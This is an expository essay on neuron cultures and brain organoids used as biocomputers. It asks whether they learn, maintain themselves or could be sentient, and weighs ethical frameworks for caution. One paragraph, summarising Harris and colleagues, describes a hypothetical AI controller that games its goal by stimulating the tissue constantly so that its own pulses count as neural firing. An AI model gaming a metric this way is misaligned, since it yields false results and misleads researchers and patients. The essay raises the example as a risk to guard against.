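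It is still unclear whether the cultures learn from the consequences of their actions. In all three experiments, the stimulation that follows poor performance might by itself push the tissue into a state that happens to suit the task.

Animal researchers deal with this problem by testing animals in pairs. In the food-finding task, one culture in each pair would control the character as usual. Its partner would receive the same pulses at the same moments, but its spikes would control nothing. Afterwards, both would play with the feedback turned off. If only the controlling culture did better, it would have learned from the consequences of its activity. If both improved equally, the pulses alone would be enough to explain the improvement.

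Researchers could repeat the same experiment with a drug that blocks changes at synapses, to see whether the improvement depends on them, as it did in Brainoware. They could reverse the rule, so that moving away from the food brings the regular pulses, to see whether a culture can replace what it has learned. They could also test the cultures again the next day to see whether any improvement lasts. They would have to fix the settings beforehand, and ideally people outside the company would analyse the results without knowing which culture was which.

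Cortical Labs could do all of this fairly quickly. With the 12 retained settings, a move and its feedback take 6 to 12 seconds, so five episodes with rests last between about 23 and 38 minutes. The company has 120 machines at its Melbourne site, enough to run 60 pairs in an afternoon if the cultures were ready.

### Learning without feeling

If the culture in control learns and its partner doesn't, the paired experiment would be good evidence of goal-directed learning in a dish. It would still be little evidence that the culture experiences anything, since adaptive headphones also improve with use.

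A nonliving gel has improved at Pong. *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory* (Strong et al., 2024) describes an experiment that used electrodes to connect a soft, water-filled polymer to a simulated version of the game. Electric current shifts charged particles inside the gel, and they take time to move back, so the gel's present state depends on what has happened to it before. Its performance improved as this memory built up. Robbins and colleagues mention the gel as a reason to choose controls carefully when studying neurons. The experiment also shows that a system doesn't have to be alive to improve its score or hold a physical memory of past events.

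Brains also do some of their learning with little help from conscious experience. The cerebellum, which probably contributes little to consciousness, is one of the main places where animals learn to adjust their movements, roughly the skill needed to balance a pole. An organoid could therefore become excellent at balancing poles through learning that human brains also do unconsciously. ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* describes the pole-balancing organoids as too simple for anything like thought or sentience, which is consistent with saying that they learned.

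Poor learning wouldn't show that a culture feels nothing, either. People with severe amnesia can forget a conversation within minutes, though they were plainly conscious during it. Likewise, if a culture learns to balance a pole and then forgets how during a 45-minute rest, that doesn't mean it felt nothing while it was learning.

Some kinds of learning may be better evidence of consciousness than others. One is unlimited associative learning, which Jablonka and Ginsburg propose as a marker of it. An experimenter could test a culture for this kind of learning with the electrodes already under the cells. The food-finding task does not test for it, because each of its three signals always requires the same move and arrives just before that move.

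## Whether a culture of neurons maintains itself

Biological naturalists and enactivists care less about how well a culture plays a game than about whether it keeps itself alive. Together, their theories supply four conditions: a living system makes its own boundary, produces its own parts, regulates itself, and has something to lose if it fails. Although a culture consists of living cells, whether it meets these conditions depends on whether they are applied to a single neuron, to the tissue the neurons form, or to the tissue together with the machine that supports it.

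| Condition | Single neuron | Tissue | Tissue with its machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its own boundary | Yes, a membrane | An organoid forms a surface, but a flat culture's edge depends on the chip | No, people built the casing |
| Produces its own parts | Yes, though it can't divide | An organoid makes new cells for months, a flat culture very few | Only the cells |
| Regulates itself | Yes | It can steady its firing, but not its temperature, acidity or food supply | Yes, mostly through the machine's controls |
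| Has something to lose | Its life | Its life | The tissue can die, but the machine can house a new culture |

Whether the tissue as a whole meets the conditions matters most. If only the individual neurons meet them, life-based theories might give a reason to treat each of 200,000 cells as a candidate for experience, but no reason to consider the whole culture a candidate.

### Boundaries and parts

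A neuron makes the molecules of its own membrane. Pumps in the membrane push sodium out and pull potassium in, and the resulting differences in concentration make spikes possible. If the neuron runs out of energy for the pumps, the differences fade and it soon stops firing.

A flat culture has no membrane around it. On some of the chips in the food-finding experiment, Zhou and colleagues put a silicone ring around the electrodes and placed the neurons inside it, on a coating of proteins that neurons stick to. The position of the ring roughly determined the culture's edge. An organoid does better, since its cells gather into a ball without a mould, but it has no skin to control what enters. A brain considered alone would also do badly on this condition, because the body makes the skull and blood vessels that protect it. Failing the condition shows that the tissue isn't an organism, but not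 that it has no experience.

Neurons replace most of their own molecules over weeks and months. Mature neurons don't divide, in a dish or in a head, so neural tissue can maintain itself without making new ones. Organoids still produce several types of new neuron and support cell as they age, and sometimes cells resembling microglia, the brain's immune cells, according to *Using Brain Organoids to Explore Human Neurobiology*. Cortical Labs limits this process in its flat cultures. A week after placing the cells on the chip, Zhou and colleagues add a drug for one day to stop the cells multiplying.

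Needing food from outside doesn't stop a culture from maintaining itself, because autopoiesis requires a system to make its own parts, not its own raw materials. A bacterium also gets its sugar from outside. But the fluid in these experiments also contains antibiotics and a growth factor that helps neurons survive. In an animal, the immune system fights infection and other cells make the growth factor, so the laboratory is replacing some functions of the body as well as supplying food.

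### What the machine regulates

Neurons tolerate only a narrow range of conditions. *Design, Simulation, and Fabrication of a Hexagonal Microfluidic Platform for Culturing Neurons* (2025), an undergraduate engineering project, lists the usual requirements: a temperature within half a degree of 37 °C, a pH between 7.2 and 7.4, and fresh fluid every 48 to 72 hours. Carbon dioxide in the surrounding gas keeps the pH steady. Between fluid changes, glucose falls and waste builds up.

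In a person, the lungs, kidneys and liver do this work, and the brain partly controls them. A culture's neurons have no such control. If the fluid becomes too acidic, they cannot make the gas mixer correct it.

Together, the tissue and its machine regulate themselves, because a sensor detects a fall in temperature and a heater reverses it. Liu and colleagues, who ran the Braille experiment, describe the organoid, its life-support hardware and the software as three layers that have to operate as one stack. This describes the engineering well, but it doesn't make the stack a living system. A heated aquarium also combines living things with equipment that keeps them alive, but few people would call it an organism, and neither the aquarium nor the stack can build or repair its own heater.

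The core of a large organoid dies because oxygen diffuses only a fraction of a millimetre into dense tissue. In a body, cells short of oxygen release proteins that make nearby blood vessels grow towards them. Organoid cells can release the same proteins, but there are usually no vessels to respond, so the tissue cannot restore its own oxygen supply.

Researchers have tried several ways to supply the vessels. In 2018 Fred Gage's group at the Salk Institute in California implanted human brain organoids in mice, and the animals' blood vessels grew into the tissue. In 2019 In-Hyun Park's group at Yale engineered some of the stem cells to form vessel-like tubes inside an organoid. Annie Kathuria's multi-region organoid from 2025 also has rudimentary vessels. But an organoid with vessels still needs something to push fluid through them, which the heart did in the mice and a pump would have to do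 in a dish.

Tissue may be better at regulating its own activity. *Preserved functions with profound morphological reorganization in human organotypic cultures*, a 2026 preprint, followed slices of human brain tissue for several weeks. Many neurons died, the layers of the tissue broke down, and firing was erratic at first. By the fourth week, the firing had become stable and looked much the same in slices from different patients. The surviving network seems to have settled at a steady level of activity, but the more unusual cells may instead have died and left a more uniform group. In either case, steady firing does not bring the tissue more glucose.

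### From six months to seven years

Cortical Labs says the CL1 can keep neurons alive for up to six months. Talavera and Ulmann say organoid lifespans range from about 100 days for FinalSpark's to 15 months or more for others. They calculate that the longest of these lifespans is a quarter of a supercomputer's working life.

A group led by Paola Arlotta at Harvard has since kept organoids alive for much longer. The group documented five years of growth and kept some organoids for two more years before ending the experiment, according to Cottier's *‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains*. Harvard University says the organoids lasted three times as long as the previous record, and that each is the size of a peppercorn and contains more than a million cells. The results appeared in *Nature* in August, after an October 2025 preprint, as *Human brain organoids record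 the passage of time over multiple years* (Faravelli, Antón-Bolaños and colleagues, 2026).

Chemical marks build up on human DNA with age, and the marks in the organoids matched their time in culture. In another experiment, the group took cells that could still turn into neurons from nine-month-old organoids and mixed them with similar cells from 15-day-old ones. Within two weeks, the older cells were producing types of neuron that normally appear after two months. Organoid tissue can therefore retain the ability to make new neurons for at least nine months.

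The neurons did less well than the tissue as a whole. They began to lose their signals after about a year, according to The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule*. It quotes Arlotta as saying "the neurons were suffering", by which she meant they were in poor health. Her group then moved a new set of organoids, 70 days old, to a fluid that makes it easier for neurons to fire, with less glucose and with salt levels closer to those in the brain. After a year these organoids had more neurons, more mature synapses and stronger electrical activity than those in the ordinary fluid, and they were still firing in bursts after two years.

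NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026), a statement from the US government agency that helped fund the work, says the researchers suspect the new fluid was key to the neurons' longevity. One possible explanation is that firing helps keep a neuron healthy.

### Firing as upkeep

It is hard to see why neurons fire when they have no input, since each spike costs energy. They do so in sleeping animals, in slices of brain, in cultures and in organoids. Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, propose that some of these spikes protect the cell from its own energy supply. The argument runs as follows:

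1. A neuron runs on a molecule called ATP, which structures inside the cell called mitochondria produce. Using ATP turns it into ADP, and the mitochondria turn the ADP back into ATP.
2. Neurons keep almost no long-term energy reserves, so the mitochondria have to stay ready for a sudden burst of work.
3. When little input arrives, the neuron uses little ATP and little ADP comes back. Production stalls.
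4. Electrons then escape from the stalled machinery and form reactive oxygen species, which damage the cell in large amounts.
5. A spike uses ATP, because the cell has to pump ions back across its membrane afterwards. This supplies ADP and restarts production.

Electrons also escape when a neuron produces ATP very fast, and the neuron should then fire less. Damage is lowest at a moderate level of energy use, and Chintaluri and Vogels suggest that neurons adjust their firing to stay near it. Processing inputs may use up to 80% of a neuron's energy, so a neuron that receives no inputs could have a large surplus.

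Chintaluri and Vogels tested the idea in computer models. One model contained 10,000 neurons, each connected to about 2% of the others. When the researchers switched off the external input, activity died out. Unused energy then built up in the neurons until a few fired, and these set off the rest in bursts that resembled those recorded in real tissue.

Some biological evidence also supports the theory. Other researchers had shown that heart mitochondria produce more reactive oxygen species when energy demand is very high or very low. In certain fruit-fly neurons that control sleep, these molecules alter a channel in the membrane and make the cell fire faster. But when Chintaluri and Vogels wrote, nobody had observed these molecules building up in neurons at low demand. They proposed a direct test on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that fire without input. The theory predicts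 that these cells will die sooner if an experimenter silences them with a steady current.

Arlotta's results fit this prediction, because neurons lasted longer in a fluid that let them fire, but they don't confirm it. The fluid also had different levels of glucose and salts, which could have helped the cells directly. A better comparison would use the new fluid for every organoid and give half of them a drug that blocks spikes. If the silenced neurons died sooner, firing would be the likely reason the others survived longer.

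If Chintaluri and Vogels are right, Seth has good reason to say that signalling and self-maintenance are hard to separate in a neuron. But this point is about individual cells. A culture could contain 200,000 neurons that each manage their own energy without the culture managing anything as a unit.

### Computation that dies with its hardware

Geoffrey Hinton proposed mortal computation in 2022. Each chip would learn to use its own electrical quirks, so what it learned would be useless on any other chip. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) calls a computation immortal if its software can be separated from the hardware and run on other hardware of the same type, and mortal otherwise. The paper argues that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one.

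Zhou and colleagues can copy the 12 best combinations of pulse settings from their food-finding experiment to any CL1, but they can't copy the connections that a culture formed while it was learning. Those connections are lost when the culture dies, and its replacement has to learn from the beginning.

A system can be mortal in this sense without being alive. Talavera and Ulmann note that analogue electronic chips may also count as mortal, since small differences in manufacturing make each one unique. Such a chip can lose what it has learned, but it does nothing to maintain itself.

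Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, set a stricter standard. Their definition has five parts, which in plain terms require a mortal computer to:

- have a physical boundary and an internal structure that models its surroundings;
- have states it must stay in to persist, which lead it to act to get resources;
- keep those states steady, as a metabolism does;
- infer, learn and change its own structure according to the free energy principle;
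- have its hardware and its computation designed together.

They then distinguish three classes of machine. A homeostatic machine keeps its vital states within limits, an allostatic one also adjusts before a need arises, and an autopoietic one can repair and copy itself as well.

Ororbia and Friston list organoids among existing mortal computers, which seems generous. An organoid's cells meet much of the definition, but the tissue doesn't act to get resources, which people supply on a schedule.

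### Fed whether it hits or misses

The "food" in the food-finding task is a position on a grid, while the cells themselves feed on glucose in the fluid around them. During the task, Zhou and colleagues changed this fluid by hand every day in three of their four groups of cultures and used the machine's pump in the fourth. They describe no link between the fluid and the score.

Suppose one culture reaches the virtual food 20 times in a day and another never reaches it. That evening both receive the same fluid, with the same amount of glucose. What the Pong cultures were fed also did not depend on how well they played.

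Playing does affect the cells' energy, because every spike uses some. But the amount depends on how much the neurons fire, not on whether they fire after a success. If the researchers swapped the pulses that follow hits with those that follow misses, the amounts of energy used after each would swap too.

A laboratory could make survival depend on success by throwing away cultures that played badly. That wouldn't satisfy Di Paolo's condition of adaptivity, which requires a system to detect that it is approaching a limit and respond. A culture about to be discarded would get no warning, because nothing in its fluid would change beforehand.

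How much it matters whether a culture maintains itself depends on the theory. It makes no difference to biopsychists, who think each cell feels because it is alive, however it gets its glucose. It also makes little difference to Jablonka and Ginsburg, who look for an advanced form of learning and could in principle find it in an animal fed by hand.

If experience depends on metabolism inside neurons, as Seth argues it may, then a culture meets that condition however it is fed. But Seth also explains emotion as the way it feels for a brain to regulate a body, and a culture that controls none of its own supplies does no such regulating.

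The question is most important to enactivists, who hold that things matter to a system because its own activity keeps it in existence. Each neuron keeps itself in existence this way. The tissue is precarious because it can die, but what it does as a whole has no effect on whether it dies. An enactivist can therefore deny that a missed ball means anything to the culture.

Mark Solms's theory, which ties feeling to a creature's needs, gives a miss no particular reason to feel bad, but it has a less obvious implication. If the tissue could feel anything, the hours before a change of fluid would be a more likely time for distress, as glucose ran low and waste built up. (Solms locates the source of feeling in the brainstem, which these cultures don't have, so he needn't accept that they feel anything.)

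### A heart organoid and a patient on life support

A heart organoid is a useful check on the four conditions. It would get nearly the same answers as a neural organoid in the table at the start of this section. Its cells make their own membranes, replace their own molecules, regulate their energy and can die. They are electrically active and beat without instructions. The tissue organises itself from stem cells and depends on an incubator and a supply of fluid.

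A heart organoid meets the conditions as well as a neural organoid does, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. A biopsychist can accept that it feels something, or at least that its cells do. Everyone else has to conclude that meeting the conditions to that degree is not enough for experience. If a neural organoid is a better candidate, the reason must be something about neurons or how they are organised. This fits the view that life is necessary for experience but not sufficient.

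Conscious patients on life support are a test of whether the conditions are necessary. A ventilator moves air through the patient's lungs, a dialysis machine cleans the blood, and a pump delivers food through a tube at a rate that doesn't depend on how well the patient performs any task. Some patients are awake while a machine outside the body adds oxygen to their blood. Clearly, neither depending on machines nor being fed regardless of performance prevents experience.

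Much of what healthy people do has no effect on their survival either, yet they can still mind losing a game of Pong. So the fact that a game doesn't affect a culture's survival isn't enough to show that the culture feels nothing while playing.

An enactivist can reply that the patient's body still regulates itself in many other ways, such as by changing its heart rate, adjusting its blood sugar and fighting infection. The patient also cares about the crossword because, over their lifetime, many other things have affected their survival. A culture of neurons has neither this continuing regulation nor this history.

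The reply is reasonable, but it changes what the culture is said to lack. The culture differs from the patient in that, as a unit, it regulates almost nothing that keeps it alive and never has, not in needing life support or in playing a game that has no link to its food supply. No patient can show whether this difference is enough to rule out experience, because doctors have never taken over every form of regulation in a person who stayed awake.

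### Making the food depend on the firing

It would be fairly easy to let a culture's activity control its own supply of nutrients, as in the virtual-animal experiment suggested earlier. A CL1 already has software that counts spikes and a pump that can deliver fluid, so a programmer could make the spike count control the pump.

Silva (2026), in the single-author preprint *Autopoietic Computing and the Emergence of Sentience in Brain Organoids*, proposes a system of this kind and tests it in a simulation with no living cells. Silva argues that biocomputing treats neurons as components for solving other people's problems, and that sentience arises only when a system has to work to survive.

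The first simulated network has 100 neurons. Each starts with an energy level of 1, loses some of it over time and spends 0.03 on every spike. A neuron whose energy falls below 0.1 dies permanently. Every 50 milliseconds, the program counts the spikes in the whole network. If there are between 5 and 40, a valve opens and every neuron gains 0.2. The neurons therefore gain energy only if they fire between one and eight times a second on average.

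In the first network, every neuron excites the others. The network fires too much, the valve stays shut, and all the neurons die within 400 milliseconds. The firing kills them, since a silent neuron with no food would last about three and a half seconds. Silva then makes a fifth of the neurons inhibitory and lets the connections change with use. After a difficult start, this second network settles into the permitted range and its energy recovers. Later versions link two networks so that each one's food depends on the other's firing, and then let one network use energy to keep the other's valve open.

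Silva interprets the second network as having developed a basic self that can tell its own actions from outside noise, and the later ones as having social and narrative identities. The results don't require this interpretation. Inhibitory neurons reduce firing in almost any network, so they alone could explain why the second one survived. That network differs from the first in both inhibition and learning, which makes it hard to tell whether learning played any part. A network with inhibition but fixed connections would be a useful control.

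The preprint concludes that sentience is "a fundamental tool for biological energy management" and that a system without feeling would waste energy and fall apart. But equations describe everything the surviving network does, and none of them includes a term for feeling, so the simulation is more naturally read as an example of a system that manages its energy without feeling. According to Silva, real mortality also requires hardware that can't be restored, but anyone can restart this program with all its neurons alive.

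The valve is still a helpful idea because it shows what a living culture would need to meet the stricter conditions as a unit. The culture's combined firing would have to affect a supply that its cells depend on. A shortage would have to develop slowly enough for the cells to respond before they died, and their response would have to restore the supply. None of the published tasks described so far has this arrangement.

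The choice of rule would matter a good deal. If Chintaluri and Vogels are right, neurons that are short of energy fire less, so an engineer could set the valve to open whenever firing dropped. The culture would then feed itself without having to learn anything, much as a thermostat turns on the heating. If the valve opened only when firing rose, the culture would have to overcome its cells' normal response to an energy shortage, and it might starve.

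A culture could also seem to adapt when it was only losing cells. If neurons with the wrong pattern of firing died first, the rest would score better without changing. Researchers could check for this by counting the living cells and reversing the rule. A culture that regulates itself should be able to find the new pattern, while one that had only lost its unsuitable neurons would probably fail.

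The enactivist objection that an engineer wrote the rule would be weaker if the neurons' firing controlled their food supply physically rather than through software. If the muscle in an assembloid of cortex and muscle squeezed the tube carrying the tissue's nutrients, the neurons would have to keep the muscle contracting to stay alive. Someone would still have to build the tube, but the tissue would then pump its own nutrients, which is part of what a body does.

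Such an assembloid would meet the condition of having something to lose more fully than any culture so far. A heart organoid attached to the same tube could meet it too, by beating, without any neurons. So a theory that requires a system to work for its own survival would still need a reason why the assembloid might feel something and the heart organoid wouldn't.

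## How cautious to be while sentience is uncertain

Laboratories and companies have to decide how to treat neural tissue before anyone knows which theory of consciousness is right. One guide is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* explains that the principle originally held that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. For example, if a chemical seems to be killing fish, a government might restrict it without waiting for proof.

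The risk with organoids is that they could suffer with no way to show it. In *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022) argue that if treating organoids as unconscious might harm them, researchers should proceed as if they were conscious. Researchers could then ask what kinds of experience an organoid might have, which affects how it should be treated. For example, an organoid that experienced only a faint glow would not need pain relief.

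The precautionary principle needs a minimum standard of evidence. Nobody can prove that a kidney organoid or a thermostat feels nothing, so a rule that required such proof before withholding protection would cover both and be useless.

### Sentience candidates

In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, Birch (2024) proposes that a system is a sentience candidate if the evidence for its sentience meets two conditions. The evidence must suggest a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore when making decisions that affect the system. It must also be detailed enough for people to identify what might harm the system and to design and assess precautions.

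Calling a system a sentience candidate means that people would be reckless or negligent if they put it at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate, even though it may well turn out not to be sentient.

To decide what counts as realistic, Birch suggests that scientists who disagree about sentience could still agree on which positions to take seriously in practice. He lists five, from the narrowest to the broadest:

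| What sentience requires | Which animals could have it |
|---|---|
| Brain mechanisms found only in primates | Primates |
| Mechanisms special to the mammalian cortex | Mammals |
| The cortex, or another structure that does a similar job | Mammals, and others such as birds |
| Mechanisms centred on the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem | Vertebrates |
| The midbrain, or another structure that does a similar job | Vertebrates, and others such as insects |

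Birch leaves out narrower views, such as the claim that sentience requires language, because people who temporarily lose their language after a brain injury can often describe later what they experienced. He also leaves out biopsychism, which holds that even single cells are sentient. He excludes the full version of integrated information theory because it implies that even kidney organoids have some form of consciousness, a claim for which he sees no empirical support. Seth's biological naturalism is compatible with the list because it adds only the requirement that the system be alive, which neural tissue already meets.

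The list is Birch's judgement of what scientists ought to agree on, and advocates of integrated information theory would presumably dispute it. He acknowledges that deciding what it would be irresponsible to ignore is partly a value judgement. But a regulator who acted on every theory of consciousness would end up protecting kidney tissue, and waiting for scientists to settle on one theory could take decades.

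### The brainstem rule

Sceptics often point out that organoids are tiny. According to *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, most organoids grown without fluid pumped through them have fewer than 100,000 neurons. Birch doesn't find this persuasive, because he counts bees as sentience candidates and they have only about a million neurons. Having many neurons doesn't guarantee sentience either, as the cerebellum shows.

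Birch focuses on the brainstem instead. When a patient's brainstem has permanently stopped working, doctors treat the patient as dead and may remove organs for donation. All five positions in the table support this practice, for different reasons. If feeling arises in the midbrain, which is part of the brainstem, it ends when the brainstem stops working. If it arises in the cortex, it still needs the brainstem, much as a computer needs its power cable to run programs. Current organoids have no working brainstem, so Birch thinks it is reasonable to doubt that they are sentient.

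This leads to his "brainstem rule", under which a neural organoid of any size is a sentience candidate if it develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. For instance, someone might attach a living mouse brainstem to a human organoid.

An artificial brainstem would also count, which could matter for biocomputing. If a company wrote software that used electrodes to move a cortical organoid between sleep-like and waking activity, the organoid could become a sentience candidate without containing any brainstem tissue. Pausing its training for an hour would not be enough.

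Meeting the rule is enough to make an organoid a candidate, but Birch doesn't claim that it is necessary. An organoid without a brainstem could still qualify under another theory. Birch and Heather Browning proposed a broader rule earlier, which *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* quotes. They called for proportionate regulation if an organoid contained any structure that is sufficient for human consciousness according to a credible theory.

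Croxford and Bayne would object that an organoid with a brainstem has still never had a body. Birch agrees that scepticism is the right starting point for tissue outside an animal, but he doesn't want it to become a fixed assumption. Doctors have good evidence that destroying the brainstem ends sentience, but nobody has comparable evidence about whether sentience would continue if the brainstem kept working and the rest of the body were gone.

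Birch considers two ways a government could respond if researchers create a candidate. It could ban that type of organoid, temporarily or indefinitely, while still allowing simpler ones, or it could allow the research under a licensing system like the one for animal experiments. He proposes that any permitted research on a candidate should go through ethical review and a weighing of harms and benefits, and that researchers should have to explain why a simpler organoid wouldn't do. He doesn't expect reviewers to agree on a probability of sentience, but he thinks they can compare risks in broad terms, as they already do for animals.

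### Limits based on fetal development

Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, use the fetus as a guide. Some estimates put the start of consciousness at about 25 weeks of pregnancy and the start of pain at about 30. Because these estimates are uncertain, they set their limit at 20 weeks, below which they hold that an organoid needs only the protections that already apply to human tissue and stem cells.

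When organoids might be sentient, research should go ahead only if the benefits outweigh the possible harms and non-sentient material wouldn't work. Researchers should use as few organoids as possible, choose ones with no more capacity for suffering than the study needs, and keep any suffering to a minimum. They shouldn't cause severe, long-term suffering unless the goal is critically important. If mature organoids interact with their surroundings and might develop advanced mental abilities, researchers would also have to screen for those abilities and meet any needs that came with them, possibly including a need for company.

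Koplin and Savulescu argue that even a conscious organoid would not have an absolute right to be left alone. They reserve such a right for persons, who have capacities such as rationality and self-awareness, and they point out that most people accept some experiments on conscious animals.

An organoid doesn't have a single fetal age, so a limit in weeks is imprecise. *Playing Brains* reports that cortical neurons grown for two and a half months resemble those of a fetus 19 to 24 weeks after conception. But the multi-region organoid that Annie Kathuria's group made in 2025 resembles the brain of a 40-day-old fetus. An organoid's cells could therefore be past the limit while its overall structure is far below it. Koplin and Savulescu refer to structure, which puts current organoids in the lowest tier. On a strict reading, a piece of cortex might never reach the limit, however long it lived,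 because a 20-week fetus has a whole brain.

The two approaches could therefore give different answers. A very small assembloid with a working brainstem could be a sentience candidate under Birch's rule even if it looked nothing like a 20-week fetal brain. A large, mature cortical organoid with no brainstem might exceed the fetal limit without meeting Birch's rule. When surgeons disconnect a human hemisphere from the brainstem and thalamus, its cortex falls into sleep-like activity. If that evidence is a good guide, the small assembloid deserves more concern.

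### How far resemblance can guide caution

In a 2023 paper, the philosopher Sarah Diner criticised the practice of judging organoids by their similarity to brains. Kataoka, Niikawa and colleagues cite her in *Beyond consciousness* to support their points that comparisons with human brains may not account for how differently organoids are built, and that if an organoid did become conscious, its consciousness might be unlike anything scientists currently understand. They think this difference is especially likely in assembloids, because a laboratory can fuse regions in combinations that no fetus has.

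The criticism applies most directly to the fetal limit. A 20-week fetus is a useful guide only if the tissue develops in roughly the same way, and an assembloid of four selected parts does not. The criticism applies less to Birch's rule because an artificial device can satisfy it, but that rule also relies on what brainstems do in humans and other animals.

Resemblance to humans and other animals still matters, because they are the only source of evidence about what a conscious brain needs. Diner's point is a better reason to treat the comparison as one-sided than to abandon it. A close match in the relevant mechanism can justify precautions, but a poor match is weak evidence that a very different kind of tissue feels nothing.

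A 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues also applies the precautionary principle to organoids. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, an organoid's resemblance to a fetal brain doesn't establish that it has experiences, and the tools for observing organoids often can't distinguish simple electrical activity from more integrated activity. The summary recommends matching restrictions to what each kind of tissue can do and reviewing them regularly as methods improve. This is close to Birch's approach, but the summary gives no threshold as definite as his.

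### The case against worrying now

Many scientists and ethicists think this debate already gets too much attention. Thomas Hartung, who helped to found organoid intelligence, told Spichak that the experiments are still "so far away" from producing anything relevant for ethicists. (An ethicist nevertheless sits in on all of his laboratory's meetings, so that the group can discuss problems before they arise.)

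Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, argue that talk of consciousness draws attention away from problems that exist today. They sort the risks of combining organoids with AI by the strength of the evidence. Researchers have already observed contaminated cells, large differences between batches, biased data and the use of people's data without consent in related fields. The paper places consciousness in its weakest category, for risks that people have speculated about without evidence either way.

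One of their examples applies directly to biocomputing. When an electrode stimulates tissue, the pulse looks like a large spike in the recording. An AI program meant to make the neurons fire more could learn to stimulate them constantly, because its own pulses would be counted as firing. It might also push the tissue into abnormal activity, such as seizures. Either problem could lead a laboratory to publish false results or a clinic to choose the wrong drug for a patient, whether or not the tissue felt anything.

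Harris and colleagues also point to a possible double standard. Scientists have long kept alive pieces of brain surgically removed from people or animals. These pieces can be much larger than an organoid, with mature structure and perhaps traces of old memories, yet scientists generally treat them as unconscious. If that is right, it is hard to see why less developed tissue should cause alarm. Harris and colleagues would rather see the effort go into protecting animals that can clearly suffer.

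Kataoka and colleagues support research on how to detect consciousness but say that consciousness may not be the most immediate ethical concern. In the studies they review, patients, donors and members of the public also raised issues of consent, privacy, commercial use and access to treatments, which matter even if no organoid ever feels anything. A person who gave skin cells for medical research might object to a company renting out neurons made from those cells to play games.

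Media coverage gives the complaint some support. *Media portrayal of ethical and social issues in brain organoid research* found that 61% of its sample of articles discussed artificial consciousness, while 8% discussed control of the technology and 5% ownership. But these figures cover only journalism, so they don't show that ethics committees neglected consent or data protection as a result.

Birch agrees with Harris and colleagues more than their conclusions suggest. Like them, he compares organoids with brain tissue removed in surgery, and the comparison makes him sceptical that current organoids are conscious. But it can't settle whether a future assembloid with a working brainstem would be conscious, because cortex removed in surgery has no brainstem. Harris and colleagues call the usual arguments against organoid consciousness too simple, and accept that ethicists should identify early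 warning signs.

Their ranking also leaves out how bad each risk would be. People insure their houses against fire even though burst pipes are more common. A small chance of creating thousands of suffering organoids could deserve some attention now, especially if the precautions take little money or effort. Some precautions would help with both kinds of problem. For example, a complete record of every pulse would reveal whether a program was counting its own stimulation, and it would also show what stimulation the tissue had received if scientists later concluded that it could suffer.

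Reassuring assessments can also go out of date quickly. *Human brain organoids and their ethical issues* describes a position paper of 18 October 2022 which said that transplanting human organoids into animals didn't automatically require additional rules. Six days earlier, another group had shown for the first time that transplanted human organoids could become a working part of an animal's brain. The group could change how rats sought rewards by activating the human tissue. The position paper's claims about what transplants could do therefore needed checking almost as soon as it appeared, though the experiment doesn't prove the paper wrong.

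### What delay would cost

Stopping research could also cause suffering. In 2013, scientists used organoids to study microcephaly, a condition in which a child's brain is unusually small. They found that neurons were forming too early, a mechanism that mouse studies had not captured, according to *Advances in patient-derived brain organoid models and emerging ethical questions*. If a ban had prevented that work, no one would have known that a discovery had been lost. Koplin and Savulescu consider the prospect of halting organoid research at least as alarming as that of conscious organoids.

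A ban on organoid research might not reduce suffering in laboratories. Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, warn that researchers who can't use organoids may use animals, which are more certain to suffer and may suffer more. They also think it would be inconsistent to forbid research on possibly sentient organoids while allowing it on mice. They suggest judging a study by how important its aim is, whether the method suits the aim, whether a better option exists and whether the method goes further than necessary, with stronger justification required the closer an organoid comes to sentience.

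Some of these critics have a commercial interest. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs is the second of the paper's 30 authors. He and a colleague at the company also helped write *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World* (Kagan, Duc and colleagues), which questioned how other ethicists had applied the precautionary principle to organoids. Their interest doesn't make their arguments wrong. The point about animals is strong, but it applies only where organoids replace animals, and a culture that plays Doom doesn't replace any.

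The downside of caution also depends on how much research it stops. A ban on all neural organoids would block work on microcephaly, Zika and many other conditions. A ban limited to organoids with working brainstems would currently stop very little, because Birch knows of none with sleep-wake cycles. This narrower ban would hold back more research if scientists found a disease that they could study only in such tissue.

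### One tissue, two uses

Suppose a laboratory grows an assembloid of cortex, thalamus and brainstem that falls asleep and wakes up by itself. It is a sentience candidate under Birch's rule. Two groups each ask for 60 assembloids from the same batch.

A hospital group wants to study a severe childhood epilepsy that existing drugs don't control. It will trigger seizures in each assembloid for an hour a week over 12 weeks and test possible treatments. A company wants to rent out its 60 assembloids as processors for eight hours a day over 180 days. It will train them with the feedback method from Cortical Labs' food-finding experiment, in which the feedback lasts twice as long as the move. If half the moves lead to random pulses, the assembloids will receive those pulses for a third of the running time.

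Koplin and Savulescu's conditions give different results for the two projects:

| Condition | Epilepsy study | Commercial processor |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh possible harms | Plausible, if the results could lead to a treatment | Depends on the customer's task, and very unlikely for a game |
| Non-sentient material wouldn't work | Plausible, if the seizures involve all three regions | Unlikely, since ordinary chips can do the tasks shown so far |
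| As few organoids as possible | The number needed for a reliable comparison | No natural limit, since more customers mean more units |
| As little suffering as possible | Stop each seizure as soon as the result is clear | Shorten or replace the random pulses |
| No severe, long-term suffering | 12 hours of seizures each | 480 hours of random pulses each |

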